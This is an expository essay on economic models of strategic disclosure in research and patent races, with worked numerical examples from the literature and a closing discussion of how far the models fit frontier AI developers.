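# When a technology leader gains by publishing: economic models of strategic disclosure and their fit to frontier AI

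## Research races and what a publication changes in them

In a research race, several competitors pay to pursue the same discovery, nobody knows when it will come, and the first to make it takes most or all of the prize, which may be a patent, a market or a strategic advantage. Economists began formally modeling such races in the late 1970s, mostly with patents in mind, and now apply the models to artificial intelligence as well. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), for instance, studies two AI developers whose competition could end in disaster for both.

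Strategic disclosure means deliberately releasing information to rivals while the race is still on. Economists and legal scholars have found a number of situations in which it leaves the leader (the competitor in front) better off, even though the follower (the competitor behind, or "laggard" in older papers) can read whatever the leader publishes and may use it to catch up. Most of their arguments start from the same few models of a race.

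### Races with one stage

*Market Structure and Innovation* (Loury, 1979) sets out the simplest model. Each firm spends a sum at the start, which determines its hazard, the rate at which it makes the discovery given that it has not made it yet. Spending more raises the hazard, though beyond some point each extra dollar adds less. A firm with hazard h makes the discovery by time t with probability 1 − e^(−ht). The first firm to make the discovery takes the prize, and the others get nothing.

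A firm's chance of winning, p, is then its hazard divided by the sum of all the firms' hazards. If one firm has a hazard of 0.3 a year and its only rival has 0.2, the first wins 60 percent of the time, and the discovery takes two years on average (1 divided by 0.5). Loury found that when more firms enter, each spends less, yet the discovery still comes sooner. Together the firms also spend more than they would if they could agree on a budget, because they duplicate each other's work.

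In the model, past work brings neither firm closer to success, so one firm can outspend the other but can't pull ahead. If five years pass and neither has succeeded, the odds are still 60 to 40 and the expected wait is still two years.

### Why followers give up, and why they sometimes do not

*Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) models races in which experience affects a firm's chance of discovery. In its first example, a firm's hazard rate rises with the time it has already spent on the problem, so research loses money early on and becomes profitable only later. A firm working alone can expect a profit, but if two firms both persist until the discovery, each can expect a loss.

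If one firm starts slightly earlier, it will be the first to reach the level of experience at which staying in pays even against a rival who also stays. From then on it will never leave, so the follower, still facing a loss, will have to quit. The follower foresees this, so it does better to quit at once and save the money. The argument works for a headstart of any size, and Fudenberg and colleagues call the result ε-preemption, after the mathematical symbol for an arbitrarily small quantity. The follower may be nearly as likely to win as the leader, but it quits because it can never become the favourite.

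This reasoning fails when the follower can leapfrog, that is, overtake the leader without first drawing level. If the project consists of a preliminary invention and then a final design, a follower with less experience may, by luck, make the preliminary invention first. It then has better prospects than the old leader, which may be the one to give up.

It can also happen because firms cannot watch each other closely. In another of the 1983 examples, a firm chooses in each period between standing still, taking one step, and taking two steps at more than double the cost, and it learns its rival's choice only afterwards. A follower two or more steps behind drops out, while one that is a single step behind gambles. If the prize is 100, a single step costs 8 and a double step costs 20, and the leader is one step from the finish and the follower two, then the follower quits 76 percent of the time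 and otherwise takes the double step. The leader takes the double step 60 percent of the time to guard against being caught. The shorter the delay before firms see each other's moves, the smaller the deficit from which a follower will keep competing, until ε-preemption returns. The leader's problem here is that it cannot see what the follower is doing, and publishing its own results does not change that.

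Grossman and Shapiro (1985), in *Dynamic R&D Competition*, let firms choose how hard to work at every moment of a race with two equally difficult stages. Each firm knows at once when the other completes a stage. The leader spends more than the follower, and if the follower draws level, both spend more, because the leader then has more to lose and the follower has more to win. A follower may also drop out. In the simulations, this was most likely when fixed costs were high, the prize was small or firms discounted the future heavily. No follower that stayed in the simulated races raised its spending. Harris and Vickers (1987), in *Racing with Uncertainty*, also found that the leader tries harder than the follower and that effort rises as the gap closes.

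Economists call this the discouragement effect, and they see it outside research too. *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests* (2026) cites its use to explain why an early win in New Hampshire matters so much in American presidential primaries. The paper also lists factors that may weaken the effect, including smaller prizes along the way and uncertainty about the cost of effort.

Real followers may not behave like this. In *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation*, Doraszelski (2003) gives two examples. Intel responded to the power-saving chip that Transmeta unveiled in 2000 by pledging to match it by mid-2001, and the Human Genome Project moved its target date from 2005 to 2003 after Celera Genomics challenged it in 1998. Neither is a clean test, since Intel was by far the larger firm and the genome project had no profit to protect, but Doraszelski also cites several empirical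 studies that found trailing firms trying to catch up. In his own model, past work keeps adding to a firm's chance of success, so a firm with a large stock of knowledge can ease off, and the follower eventually works harder than the leader.

According to *Suppression and Empowerment in Contests* (2026), one firm's lead can raise or lower what the other gets from an extra unit of effort, depending on how strong patents are, how easily firms can reverse-engineer a product and how much knowledge leaks. Anyone who argues for publishing on the grounds that the follower will give up therefore has to show why that particular follower would do so in its industry.

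### What a publication carries

Knowledge leaks between rivals even when nobody publishes. Economists call the part that rivals can use for free a "spillover", and a publication is a spillover that the leader chooses. Its effect depends heavily on s, the share of the gap that it lets the follower close. Song and Zhao (2016), in *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure*, take the extreme case of s = 1, where once a firm discloses its solution to the first stage of a project, both firms start the second stage from the same position. A firm in their model may still disclose, because doing so secures a separate reward for the first stage before the rival can claim a share.

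*Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress* (2026) offers some evidence on how much open results speed up everyone else. It compares phases in which participants could see the best solutions so far with phases in which nobody disclosed anything. The open phases produced about 2.3 times as many new records over the same interval. When solutions stay hidden, the record holder can keep improving its own in small steps, while everyone else has to beat a solution they cannot see. A leader gives up that advantage by publishing.

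The effect of a publication on a race depends on what the leader releases. A company that flies a new jet engine at an air show makes a capability disclosure, from which rivals learn that the engine works and perhaps how well. If it publishes the blueprints, it makes a method disclosure, and rivals learn how to build the engine. If it sells the engine, it earns money, but any rival can buy one and take it apart. For an AI developer, the equivalents are a test score, a paper that explains how it trained the model, and a model open to customers.

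Lichtman, Baker and Kraus (2000), in *Strategic Disclosure in the Patent System*, identify three effects of disclosure by a firm that has completed the first stage of its research. Rivals learn how far along the firm is and revise their estimates of their own chances, and they also get technical help. The value of the prize changes too, because published material becomes prior art, the public knowledge against which a patent office judges whether an invention is new and not obvious. Lichtman and colleagues note that a disclosure can sometimes reveal the leader's position while giving away little of the invention, roughly as the flight at the air show does. Publishing the blueprints would have all three effects in full.

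### A test for whether publishing pays

Let W be the value of the prize, p the leader's chance of winning it and c the cost of continuing. A leader that stays silent can expect pW − c. Write p′, W′ and c′ for the same quantities after a publication. A leader that cares only about its expected return gains by publishing only if

p′W′ − c′ > pW − c.

Suppose first that rivals do not react to the publication, so they stay in the race, work as hard as before and pursue the same project. The leader's costs stay the same, but the prize is now worth βW, where β is the share of its original value W that survives publication. If there are two competitors and one of them is sure to win, the leader's chance of winning falls from p to p − s(p − ½), because the publication closes a share s of the distance between them. Since a leader's p is above one half, and β cannot exceed 1 if publishing brings in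 no new income, neither change can help the leader.

Lichtman and colleagues give a set of figures that fits this case. Two firms each face a cost of 35 to continue towards a patent worth 100, and the leader has a 60 percent chance of getting there first. A publication by the leader closes half the gap (s = 0.5) and leaves 70 percent of the patent's value (β = 0.7). If the follower stays in regardless, the sums are these:

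| | Leader, silent | Leader, after publishing | Follower, before | Follower, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of winning | 60% | 55% | 40% | 45% |
| Value of the prize | 100 | 70 | 100 | 70 |
| Cost of continuing | 35 | 35 | 35 | 35 |
| Expected gain | 25 | 3.5 | 5 | −3.5 |

The leader loses 21.5. Most of the loss comes from the fall in the patent's value, which alone would cut the leader's expected gain to 7. The technical help alone would cut it only to 20. With a prize of 70 and unchanged costs, the leader would need at least a 60/70 chance of winning, or about 86 percent, to break even. Only a change in the follower's behaviour could raise that chance far enough.

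Such a change is likely because, as the last column shows, the follower now expects to lose 3.5 by staying and would do better to leave. Every case for publishing in a race depends on the publication changing what rivals do or what the prize is worth. Rivals may quit, ease off or turn to other work. The publication may bring in money from elsewhere, so that W′ exceeds W. Where the race endangers everyone, a leader may also value a slower rival because it makes the race safer. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) finds that firms can benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress.

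Firms' reactions to a publication can also leave the leader worse off. In Grossman and Shapiro's race, sharing the first-stage result puts the two firms level, which is when both work hardest, and the leader's expected payoff falls. Sharing can even stop a follower from dropping out. Grossman and Shapiro were studying licences, and they found cases in which licensing raises the firms' combined payoff. But the follower pays for a licence, whereas a leader that publishes its result collects no fee.

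The sign of the cost term is uncertain because models disagree about how a leader's spending changes when rivals drop out. Lichtman and colleagues expect a leader that has driven off its rivals to slow down and spend less, which would make c′ smaller than c. In Loury's model, each firm spends more when it has fewer rivals, which would make c′ larger. The difference comes largely from timing. Loury's firms commit their whole budget at the start, while in Grossman and Shapiro's model a firm can cut its spending as soon as competition eases. Grossman and Shapiro's model seems the better guide for a laboratory that pays most of its costs as it goes.

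### What rivals infer from silence

The test compares publishing with staying silent, but silence can carry information too. Rivals who cannot see inside a laboratory have to guess at its progress from what it does and does not publish. In a signalling equilibrium they guess correctly, and no competitor would do better by behaving differently, given how rivals interpret a disclosure or its absence. Lichtman and colleagues model two types of firm, one that has finished the first stage of research and one that has not. Each firm knows its own type but not its rival's.

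In a made-up example, the prize is again 100 and continuing costs 35. A follower has not finished the first stage and thinks its rival is equally likely to have finished it or not. The follower's chance of winning is 30 percent if the rival has finished and 50 percent if it has not. Without further information, the follower puts its chance at the average, 40 percent, so it expects a gain of 5 and stays in.

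Now suppose the rival can demonstrate that it has finished the first stage without revealing its method or reducing the prize. A follower that sees the demonstration puts its own chance of winning at 30 percent, expects to lose 5 and leaves. The rival then wins for certain and nets 65. If it had stayed silent, it would have expected 35 (a 70 percent chance of 100, less its cost of 35). It gains 30 by demonstrating, so it will do so if the demonstration costs less than 30.

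A firm that has not finished would gain even more from driving the follower away. It expects 15 if the follower stays and 65 if the follower leaves, so it would fake the demonstration if it could do so for less than 50. The follower would then learn nothing from a demonstration, return to its estimate of 40 percent and stay. A demonstration therefore drives the follower away only if faking it would cost a firm that has not finished more than 50, or is impossible.

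Once rivals expect finished firms to demonstrate, a follower mistakes a finished firm that keeps quiet for an unfinished one, and puts its own chance of winning at 50 percent instead of 40. In this example the follower would have stayed in the race anyway, so the mistake doesn't lower the leader's return. But where followers can also choose how hard to work, as in Grossman and Shapiro's model, a follower that thinks the race is level may well spend more. The leader's return from silence, the right-hand side of the test, would then be lower than it was before anyone expected firms to publish.

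## Publishing to block or devalue a patent

Patent offices judge inventions against the prior art, so adding to it makes later patents harder to get. Firms use this in defensive publishing, which means publishing a result to limit what rivals can patent. *Protecting Growth Options in Dynamic Markets* (Peters, Thiel and Tucci, 2013) lists IBM, Xerox, Siemens, Motorola, Yahoo, Cisco and Lenovo among the large firms that have long used disclosure strategically.

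A defensive publication lowers β, the share of the prize that remains after publication, for every firm in the race, including the publisher. A firm that expects to lose the race gives up little by publishing, so the case for it is clearest for the follower.

### How a publication raises the bar

*Publish or Perish* (Parchomovsky, 2000) shows how a firm could stop a rival's patent by publishing. Suppose one firm has designed a computer chip that is 10 percent faster than the best available, and wants to patent it. Its rival has a chip that is only 5 percent faster than the best available, which isn't enough for a patent, but publishes the design anyway. The patent examiner now has to compare the 10 percent chip with the 5 percent chip, and the improvement may no longer look significant.

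To block or devalue a patent, a publication has to count as public, but even an obscure one can qualify. An American court accepted a doctoral thesis that a German library had indexed. *Defensive Publishing* (Henkel and Pangerl, 2008) reports that a European appeal board accepted an insert in a small-ads newspaper from the suburbs of Copenhagen. The publication also has to come early enough, which in Europe means before the date the rival files its application.

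The examiner then applies two tests, novelty and obviousness. An invention fails the novelty test if a single earlier document describes every element of it in enough detail for a skilled person to make it. Lichtman and colleagues point out that a firm that could write such a document would usually apply for the patent itself. Publishing therefore blocks patents mostly through the obviousness test, which asks whether a skilled person who knew the earlier documents would have found the invention obvious. The examiner may combine several documents for this test if something in the field suggests combining them, so a modest publication can block a patent by disclosing an element the other documents lack. The publication also remains prior art against later applications from anyone.

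Blocking can backfire, however, because American courts treat other firms' failed attempts as strong evidence that an invention was not obvious. A follower that publishes a partial result and then fails to complete the invention may help the leader's patent application.

### When a follower gains by blocking

Parchomovsky models the race as a dice game between two firms. Each pays $1 to roll a die that shows a 1 on three faces and a 4 on the other three, and may then pay another $1 to roll again. Points represent progress beyond the prior art. A patent requires six points, so a firm needs two 4s. The patent earns its owner $20 and the rival nothing. A firm with a 4 and a 1 has only five points, too few for a patent, but publishing adds those five points to the prior art and cuts a rival's eight points to three. Neither firm then gets a patent, and each earns $8 in an open market.

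If firms cannot publish, each has an expected profit of $2.88, and the race ends in a patent 44 percent of the time. If they can publish, the expected profit falls to $2.13 and the chance of a patent to 19 percent, while another 25 percent of races end in a blocking publication. The two firms' combined research spending also rises, from $3 to $3.50. A firm whose first roll is a 1 cannot win a patent, so it quits if publishing is not allowed. If publishing is allowed and its rival has rolled a 4, it pays for a second roll in the hope of blocking the rival's patent.

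Parchomovsky then loads one firm's die so that it shows a 4 on two thirds of rolls. The option to publish cuts the stronger firm's expected profit from $6.11 to $4.16 and raises the weaker firm's slightly, from $2.39 to $2.50.

The firms in the dice game decide whether to publish at the very end, when a follower knows that it has lost. Real followers often have to decide while they still have some chance of winning the patent, and by publishing they devalue a patent that might have been their own. Lichtman and colleagues work out when this is worth it. Let p_b be the follower's chance of overtaking the leader and getting the patent, and let v be the profit it can make from products that nobody can patent any more. A silent follower expects p_bW − c. If it publishes, it earns v for certain and keeps its chance at the devalued patent, so it expects v + p_bβW − c. The cost c is the same in both,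 and the follower gains by publishing only if

v > p_b(1 − β)W.

Publication destroys (1 − β)W of the patent's value. If the patent is worth 100 and β is 0.7, the loss is 30. To gain by publishing, a follower with a 10 percent chance of overtaking needs a profit of more than 3 from the open market, and one with a 40 percent chance needs more than 12.

It may not get that much. Lichtman and colleagues assume that an intact patent is worth more than everything the two firms could earn after a publication, or W > 2v + βW. This keeps v below half of the value that publishing destroys, or 15 in the example, so a follower with an even chance of overtaking should never publish. Other firms can also read the publication and enter the open market, which lowers v further.

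In 2000, Lichtman and colleagues thought that followers would rarely publish to block a leader's patent, partly because of American patent law at the time. A patent generally went to the first inventor to conceive the invention, even if someone else filed first. Once the leader had conceived it, the leader had a year to file before a follower's publication could harm the application, and could perhaps use what the follower had published. Blocking worked better before anyone had conceived the invention, but at that stage the follower might still win the patent.

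The America Invents Act of 2011 replaced this rule with one that favors the first inventor to file. Parchomovsky argued in 2000 that such a change would help publishers, because it lengthens the period in which a publication can block a patent. The legal objection of Lichtman and colleagues is therefore much weaker now, but the inequality still applies, since a follower with a real chance of winning has as much to lose as before.

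A follower may also profit from threatening to publish. In the dice game, a patent is worth $20 to its owner, while the open market is worth $16 to the two firms together. Both do better if the leader pays the follower not to publish, and with equal bargaining power the price is $10. Parchomovsky doubts that firms often make such deals, because a leader can't easily tell real threats from bluffs and may attract more threats by paying. Lichtman and colleagues are less sure that the deals are rare. A follower can show the leader a finished article and publish it if the talks fail, though it must still convince the leader that it would rather publish than keep racing, and antitrust law may forbid the deal. If firms make such deals, the number of defensive publications understates how much the option to publish affects races.

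### Setting both firms back

A follower may also publish because it still hopes to win the patent. *Defensive Publications in an R&D Race* (Bar, 2006) models a race in which a publication sets both firms back and gives the follower a chance to catch up. In the model, firms publish when they are behind and their rival is close to winning.

Henkel and Pangerl illustrate the logic with a leader that has covered 90 percent of the distance to a patentable invention and a follower that has covered 50 percent. If the follower publishes everything it has, the threshold for a patent moves up by 50 points. The leader then has 60 points to go instead of 10, and the follower has 100 instead of 50. The follower is still 40 points behind, but it has more time in which it could catch up.

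A made-up example shows how much this can matter. The invention takes ten steps, and a coin toss decides which firm completes its next step. If the leader has done nine steps and the follower five, the follower must win the next five tosses, which gives it a 3 percent chance. If the follower then publishes its five steps, the leader needs six more and the follower ten, and the follower's chance rises to 15 percent. Publishing earlier would have helped much less. When the leader has done five steps and the follower one, the follower already has a 13 percent chance, and publishing its one step raises that only to 15 percent.

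Bar finds that patient firms are more likely to publish, perhaps because publishing delays the prize. In the coin example, publishing improves the follower's chance of winning but lengthens the race from about two tosses on average to about eleven, so the follower waits longer and pays for more research. Firms are also more likely to publish when their probability of success is high, presumably because they can replace the lost progress sooner. When firms choose both how much to spend on research and whether to publish, publishing partly replaces research spending.

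Differences between the firms add further reasons to publish. A firm that still earns money from an earlier patent gains from anything that delays a replacement. A stronger firm can also gain from a longer race, because luck matters less. If the follower in the coin example completes the next step 60 percent of the time instead of 50 percent, publishing raises its chance of winning from 8 percent to 40 percent.

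### When the leader devalues its own patent

A leader can also publish to make the patent worth too little for the follower to keep competing. In the earlier example from Lichtman and colleagues, publishing cuts the patent's value from 100 to 70, and the follower leaves because it would now lose money by staying. The leader then wins for certain and nets 35 after its cost of 35, up from an expected 25.

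The leader's gain depends on how much the publication reduces the patent's value. With the same chances and costs, the follower leaves only if the reduction is more than 22 percent, and the leader gains only if it is less than 40 percent. A leader would have trouble aiming for this range, because it publishes long before an examiner or a court decides which patent claims the publication rules out.

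The leader also has to be nearly certain of winning once the follower has gone. In their formal model, Lichtman and colleagues allow for the possibility that a firm with no rivals left still fails to get the patent. If p_o is its chance of getting the patent when it is alone and p_a its chance when it is ahead of an active rival, the leader gains by publishing only if

v + p_oβW > p_aW.

If the leader earns nothing extra from the open market, p_o has to exceed the break-even chance of about 86 percent. A single remaining rival can eliminate the gain from publishing. If a third firm stays in the race with a 20 percent chance of winning, the leader expects 0.8 × 70 − 35 = 21, less than the 25 it expected before publishing. The third firm might stay because it has lower costs or wants the technology for some reason other than the patent. If the leader can earn 10 in the open market, the break-even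 chance falls to about 71 percent.

The leader also can't be sure of the follower's costs. If the follower's cost of continuing were 30 instead of 35, it would stay, and the leader's expected gain would drop from 25 to 3.5. Publishing gains the leader 10 if the follower leaves and loses it 21.5 if the follower stays, so the leader should publish only if it is at least 68 percent sure that the follower will leave. These calculations ignore what the follower learns about how far behind it is, which might persuade it to quit even if the patent kept its full value.

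A leader that publishes for this reason wants its rivals to notice, because a publication can't discourage rivals who haven't read it. A follower that only wants to block a patent may prefer that its rivals don't notice. Henkel and Pangerl heard of firms that placed a single copy in a library or considered publishing in a small Danish magazine for farmers. If such a publication holds up in court, it can block a patent even though rivals learn almost nothing from it, so s, the share of the gap it closes, is close to zero.

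Parchomovsky suggests that a leader might also publish before a follower does, then file for a patent within the year that American law allowed. Lichtman and colleagues call this an error. They argue that, under the law as it stood in 2000, the leader's publication would not stop the follower from publishing too, and would only start the one-year filing period.

### Publishing to make the race longer

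Baker and Mezzetti (2005) argue in *Disclosure as a Strategy in the Patent Race* that a firm may publish an invention while it still wants a patent, although people usually assume that publishing means the firm has decided against one. They study "targeted" disclosures, in which firms make sure the patent office knows about potentially patentable information. An invention must then be better to qualify for a patent, which prolongs the race.

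*Disclosure And Investment As Strategies In The Patent Race* (Baker, Lichtman and Mezzetti, 2000), which makes an earlier version of the argument, explains why either firm might want a longer race. A longer race gives the follower more time to catch up, as in Bar's model. It also costs more, which may discourage the follower and so help the leader.

The second effect can work even if the patent keeps its full value. Suppose the same two firms have 60 and 40 percent chances of winning a patent worth 100, and the extra work raises each firm's cost from 35 to 42. The follower's expected gain of 5 becomes an expected loss of 2, so it leaves. The leader is then certain to win and nets 58. If the follower stayed anyway, the leader's expected gain would fall from 25 to 18. A leader should therefore prolong the race only against a rival that can't afford the extra work, because a rich rival could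 stay and use the extra time while the leader's own costs rose.

### What firms do in practice

IBM, the best-known example, published the *Technical Disclosure Bulletin* from 1958 to 1998, when an outside firm took over the work. Baker and colleagues present evidence that IBM disclosed inventions in the way their model describes. Bhaskarabhatla and Pennings (2012), in *Defensive Disclosure under Antitrust Enforcement*, point to a different motive. They find that IBM disclosed more inventions defensively during its third antitrust case, and that disclosure was a less successful substitute for patenting. A company challenged over its market power may avoid patents for reasons unrelated to a race.

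Between April 2005 and November 2006, Henkel and Pangerl held 56 interviews, 44 of them with patent professionals at 37 companies, mostly large German ones. Of the 37 companies, 26 used defensive publishing. Among those that gave figures, the share of inventions they published this way ranged from under 1 percent to 35 percent, with a median between 6 and 10 percent. Eleven companies sometimes filed a cheap national patent application that they did not intend to pursue, because it would become prior art once the patent office published it.

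Hardly any of this publishing had to do with patent races. Of the 36 company interviewees who gave a view on whether a follower might publish to catch up in a race, none knew of a case. Twenty-six dismissed the idea outright, and eight of the nine who thought it possible immediately raised objections. The most common objection, which 19 people raised, was that firms rarely know how close their rivals are. Thirteen pointed out that either firm could patent its intermediate results.

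The sample was not representative and the question was about followers, so the interviews don't directly test the leader's strategy. But a leader that wants to drive a follower out also has to know roughly where the follower stands, so the most common objection applies to the leader too.

The companies published mainly to keep the right to use their own inventions, which patent professionals call "freedom to operate". Henkel and Pangerl express this as a comparison between patenting, publishing and secrecy. In the following invented example, exclusive use of an invention is worth 20 and freedom to use it is worth 40. A patent application costs 12 and a publication 1, and both give away knowledge worth 2. If the company keeps quiet, there is a 70 percent chance that someone else will make the same invention and apply for a patent on it. An application that fails still becomes prior art and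 protects the company's freedom to use the invention. The best choice then depends on how likely the office is to grant a patent:

| Chance that the office grants a patent | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of applying for a patent | 30 | 36 | 42 |
| Value of publishing | 37 | 37 | 37 |
| Value of secrecy | 40.4 | 32 | 23.6 |

Publishing is the best choice when a company is unsure whether it could get a patent and afraid that someone else might. Henkel and Pangerl found that the two reasons interviewees gave most often for publishing were this uncertainty and the wish to stop others from getting a patent that the company did not need for itself. Neither reason depends on a rival quitting or slowing down.

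Lichtman and colleagues cite the legal scholar Rebecca Eisenberg, who found signs that firms trailing in the race to map the human genome published to try to block rivals' patents. The drug company Merck, for example, created a public database of gene sequences with Washington University in 1994. But Merck needed the sequences for its own drug research, so it had reason to want them free of patents whether or not it was behind.

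*Strategic Scientific Disclosure* (2024) offers broader evidence, using the America Invents Act as a natural experiment. After the law changed, firms filed fewer patents in technologies where they lagged behind their peers, or stopped work in those areas altogether. They also published more scientific papers in those areas. This is what one would expect from Parchomovsky's argument about first-to-file rules, and the study interprets the extra papers as attempts to block competitors. But a company that gives up on patents in an area also has less reason to keep its research there secret, and Lichtman and colleagues note that firms may let employees publish for publicity or as a reward. The results fit the follower's strategy better than the leader's.

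Thompson and Kuhn find that patent races are common, particularly in information technology. This is compatible with what the German patent professionals said, because researchers can identify a race afterwards even if the firms did not know they were in one. A firm that doesn't know it is racing can't publish to influence the race.

### How much a patent matters in frontier AI

Publishing can devalue the prize this way only to the extent that the prize depends on a patent. In the example above, the patent was the whole prize, and publishing removed 30 percent of its value. If the patent instead makes up a tenth of the prize, and the rest comes from being early and having better products, the same publication removes only 3 percent. The follower stays in the race, and its expected gain rises from 5 to about 8.7, because the technical help is worth more to it than the lost patent value. The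 leader's expected gain falls from 25 to about 18.4. The follower would leave only if the patent made up at least about 74 percent of the prize.

A patent is unlikely to make up much of the prize in frontier AI. According to surveys that Henkel and Pangerl review, firms outside chemicals and pharmaceuticals consider patents relatively ineffective at protecting inventions, and rate a head start and good sales and service highly. The surveys predate today's AI industry, but the likely reasons apply to it. An AI model combines many techniques, as electronic products do, so a patent on one of them rarely covers the whole product. A patent on a training method is also hard to enforce, because its owner can't easily see how rivals trained their models. Even a rival that has read the method and may legally use it still needs the computing power and time to train its own model.

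A developer that runs its model on its own servers can sell access to it while keeping the training method secret. A patent would require it to disclose the method, and Ponce notes that later inventors may use that disclosure to develop better inventions that do not infringe the patent. Secrecy works best when others are unlikely to find the same method soon. If the chance that they do fell from the 70 percent in the table to 20 percent, secrecy would be the best choice however likely the patent office was to grant a patent. If several laboratories are working along the same lines, the chance may be much higher, which makes secrecy riskier.

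Patents still matter in neighboring fields. Thompson and Kuhn find that the winners of patent races do more follow-on innovation, and that this work stays closer to what the patent covers. An AI developer could therefore have good reason to publish a technique it already uses, so that nobody else can patent it and demand a fee. The developer would gain even if no rival left the race, but any rival could use the technique too. Publishing for this purpose makes most sense for techniques that are useful to the developer but don't keep it ahead.

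## Publishing to show rivals how far behind they are

A follower that overestimates its chances may stay in a race it should leave, whether or not the prize depends on a patent. The leader can then gain by publishing evidence of its progress if that persuades the follower to quit.

### Correcting an overconfident follower

Lichtman and colleagues illustrate this with a second set of figures. As before, the prize is worth 100 and each firm must spend 35 to continue. The leader has an 80 percent chance of winning, so it expects to gain 45. The follower has a 20 percent chance and would lose 15 on average by staying. But it knows too little about the leader's research to see this, so it puts its chance at 60 percent, expects to gain 25, and stays.

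Now suppose the leader publishes. The follower learns where it stands and gets enough technical help to raise its chance of winning to 30 percent. The patent's value falls to 85. If the follower stayed, it would expect to win 25.5, which is less than its cost of 35, so it leaves. The leader nets 50, which is 5 more than if it hadn't published.

That gain is fragile, as the leader's condition from the previous section makes clear:

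v + p_oβW > p_aW.

In this example v is zero, β is 0.85 and p_a, the leader's chance against an active rival, is 80 percent. Publishing therefore benefits the leader only if p_o, its chance with no rival left, exceeds 80/85, or about 94 percent. If the project has a one in ten chance of failing even without a rival, p_o is 90 percent, and the leader expects 41.5 after publishing, less than if it had kept quiet.

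The condition has no term for the possibility that the rival is level with the leader, because Lichtman and colleagues derive it for a race in which every firm that finishes the first stage publishes. If the rival has finished too, its own publication will devalue the patent anyway, so the leader loses nothing extra by publishing and can decide as if it were ahead.

As before, the leader also has to predict what the follower will do. Here it gains 5 if the follower leaves and loses 20.5 if the follower stays, so it should publish only if it is at least 80 percent sure that the follower will leave.

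In this example, though, the follower would leave on learning its true chance even if the patent kept its full value, so a leader that could demonstrate its progress without revealing its method would net 65. Lichtman and colleagues point out that a private demonstration to known rivals would deter them just as well as a public one, with less risk to the patent. A leader would need to go public only if it didn't know who its rivals were. However, if a rival refuses to sign a confidentiality agreement, a court may treat a private demonstration as public.

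The follower also gains from the demonstration, because it avoids an expected loss of 15. But the demonstration drives out only a follower that is too optimistic. With these costs, a follower leaves if it thinks its chance is below 35 percent. Accurate news won't drive out a follower whose true chance is 40 percent, and if that follower had thought its chance was only 30 percent, the news would keep it in.

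### Showing that the leader will continue

A follower may also be unsure whether the leader is still in the race. *Strategic Disclosure of Intermediate Research Results* (Gill, 2004) models this uncertainty. The leader has finished the first stage of a project and the follower has not. Each firm's first-stage result is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and only that firm knows it.

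Once the leader has its result, it decides whether to pay c to continue and whether to disclose the result. Disclosure reveals the exact result in a form the follower can verify. The follower sees whether the leader disclosed but not whether it continued. The follower then gets its own result and decides whether to pay c to continue.

A firm that continues always ends up with a product, whose value lies between its first-stage result and 1. A result of x therefore leads to a product worth (1 + x)/2 on average. If only one firm continues, it keeps the full value of its product. If both do, each keeps a share α of its product's value and loses the rest to competition, so a low α means strong competition. One can also read α as each firm's chance of winning a legal fight over a single patent.

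A disclosure helps the follower only if the follower's result is worse than the leader's. It then closes a share s of the gap. If the leader is at x_a and the follower is at x_b, the follower moves up to x_b + s(x_a − x_b).

The follower also learns from the disclosure that the leader is continuing, because a leader that had given up would have no reason to pay the small fee for disclosing. In the model, the disclosure makes the follower quit by proving that it will face a competitor. The size of the lead doesn't matter, since competition takes the same share of the follower's profit however good the leader's result is.

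Gill suggests Boeing as a possible example. In January 2003, Boeing gave its planned 7E7 airliner an official development designation, which it described as a signal of its commitment to build the plane. Some months later it announced it would make most of the structure, including the wings and fuselage, from composite materials.

A follower that is certain the leader is continuing should itself continue only if its result is at least

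2c/α − 1.

A follower that is certain the leader has given up needs a result of only 2c − 1 to justify continuing. If c = 0.5 and α = 0.8, that minimum is 0, so any follower can expect at least to break even. If the leader is committed to continuing, the minimum is 0.25. A follower at 0.2 should then quit, because continuing would lose it 0.02 on average.

Suppose the leader has a result of 0.6 and discloses it. If s = 0.1, the follower at 0.2 moves up to 0.24, which is still too low, so it quits. If s = 0.3, it moves up to 0.32 and stays. In the second case, the follower learns from the disclosure that the leader is continuing, but it also gains enough to compete.

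The leader doesn't know the follower's result, so it must weigh the probabilities. When the spillover s is 0.1, disclosing a result of 0.6 drives out any follower whose result is below about 0.21, so there is a 21 percent chance that the follower quits. Silence would drive out nobody, because with spillovers this low every leader that continues also discloses, and followers therefore take silence to mean that the leader has given up. Disclosure raises this leader's expected gain from 0.14 to about 0.17.

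When s is 0.3, silence works better than disclosing the same result. Silence drives out followers below about 0.18, while disclosure drives out only those below 0.1. With spillovers this high, leaders with results below about 0.18 give up, those between 0.18 and 0.41 disclose, and those above 0.41 continue without disclosing. A follower therefore has to allow for a chance of about 77 percent that a silent leader is still in the race. The best results stay secret because the follower would learn the most from them, so judging these leaders by their publications would rank the middling ones above the best.

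How much firms disclose also depends on the cost of continuing and the strength of competition. Gill distinguishes four cases, shown here with made-up values of c and α:

| Conditions | Example | Leader | Follower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low cost, competition not too strong | c = 0.3, α = 0.8 | Always continues, never discloses | Always continues |
| Moderate cost, weak competition | c = 0.5, α = 0.8 | Gives up on poor results, discloses middling ones, and discloses the best only if s is low | Quits after a disclosure if its result is below 0.25 |
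| Moderate cost, strong competition | c = 0.3, α = 0.4 | Always continues, never discloses | Quits if its result is below 0.5 |
| High cost | c = 0.6, α = 0.4 | Continues if its result is above 0.2, and may disclose | Always quits after a disclosure |

When continuing is cheap, nothing the leader discloses will make the follower quit, so disclosure can only help the follower.

With moderate costs and strong competition, a leader can deter followers as well by staying silent as by disclosing. If c = 0.3 and α = 0.4, half of all followers would rather quit than face an active leader. Even a leader with a result of zero can then expect a small profit, so it continues, and followers know that it will. They would learn nothing new about the leader's plans from a disclosure, and it might help them catch up.

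If c = 0.6 and α = 0.4, no firm can make a profit against an active rival, because even a perfect product would bring in only 0.4. A disclosure then drives out every follower, however much it helps them. In a second equilibrium, no leader discloses. Followers know that a leader continues with any result above 0.2, so they think there is an 80 percent chance that a silent leader is in the race, and they all stay out. Silence can therefore suggest weakness or strength, depending on which equilibrium followers expect.

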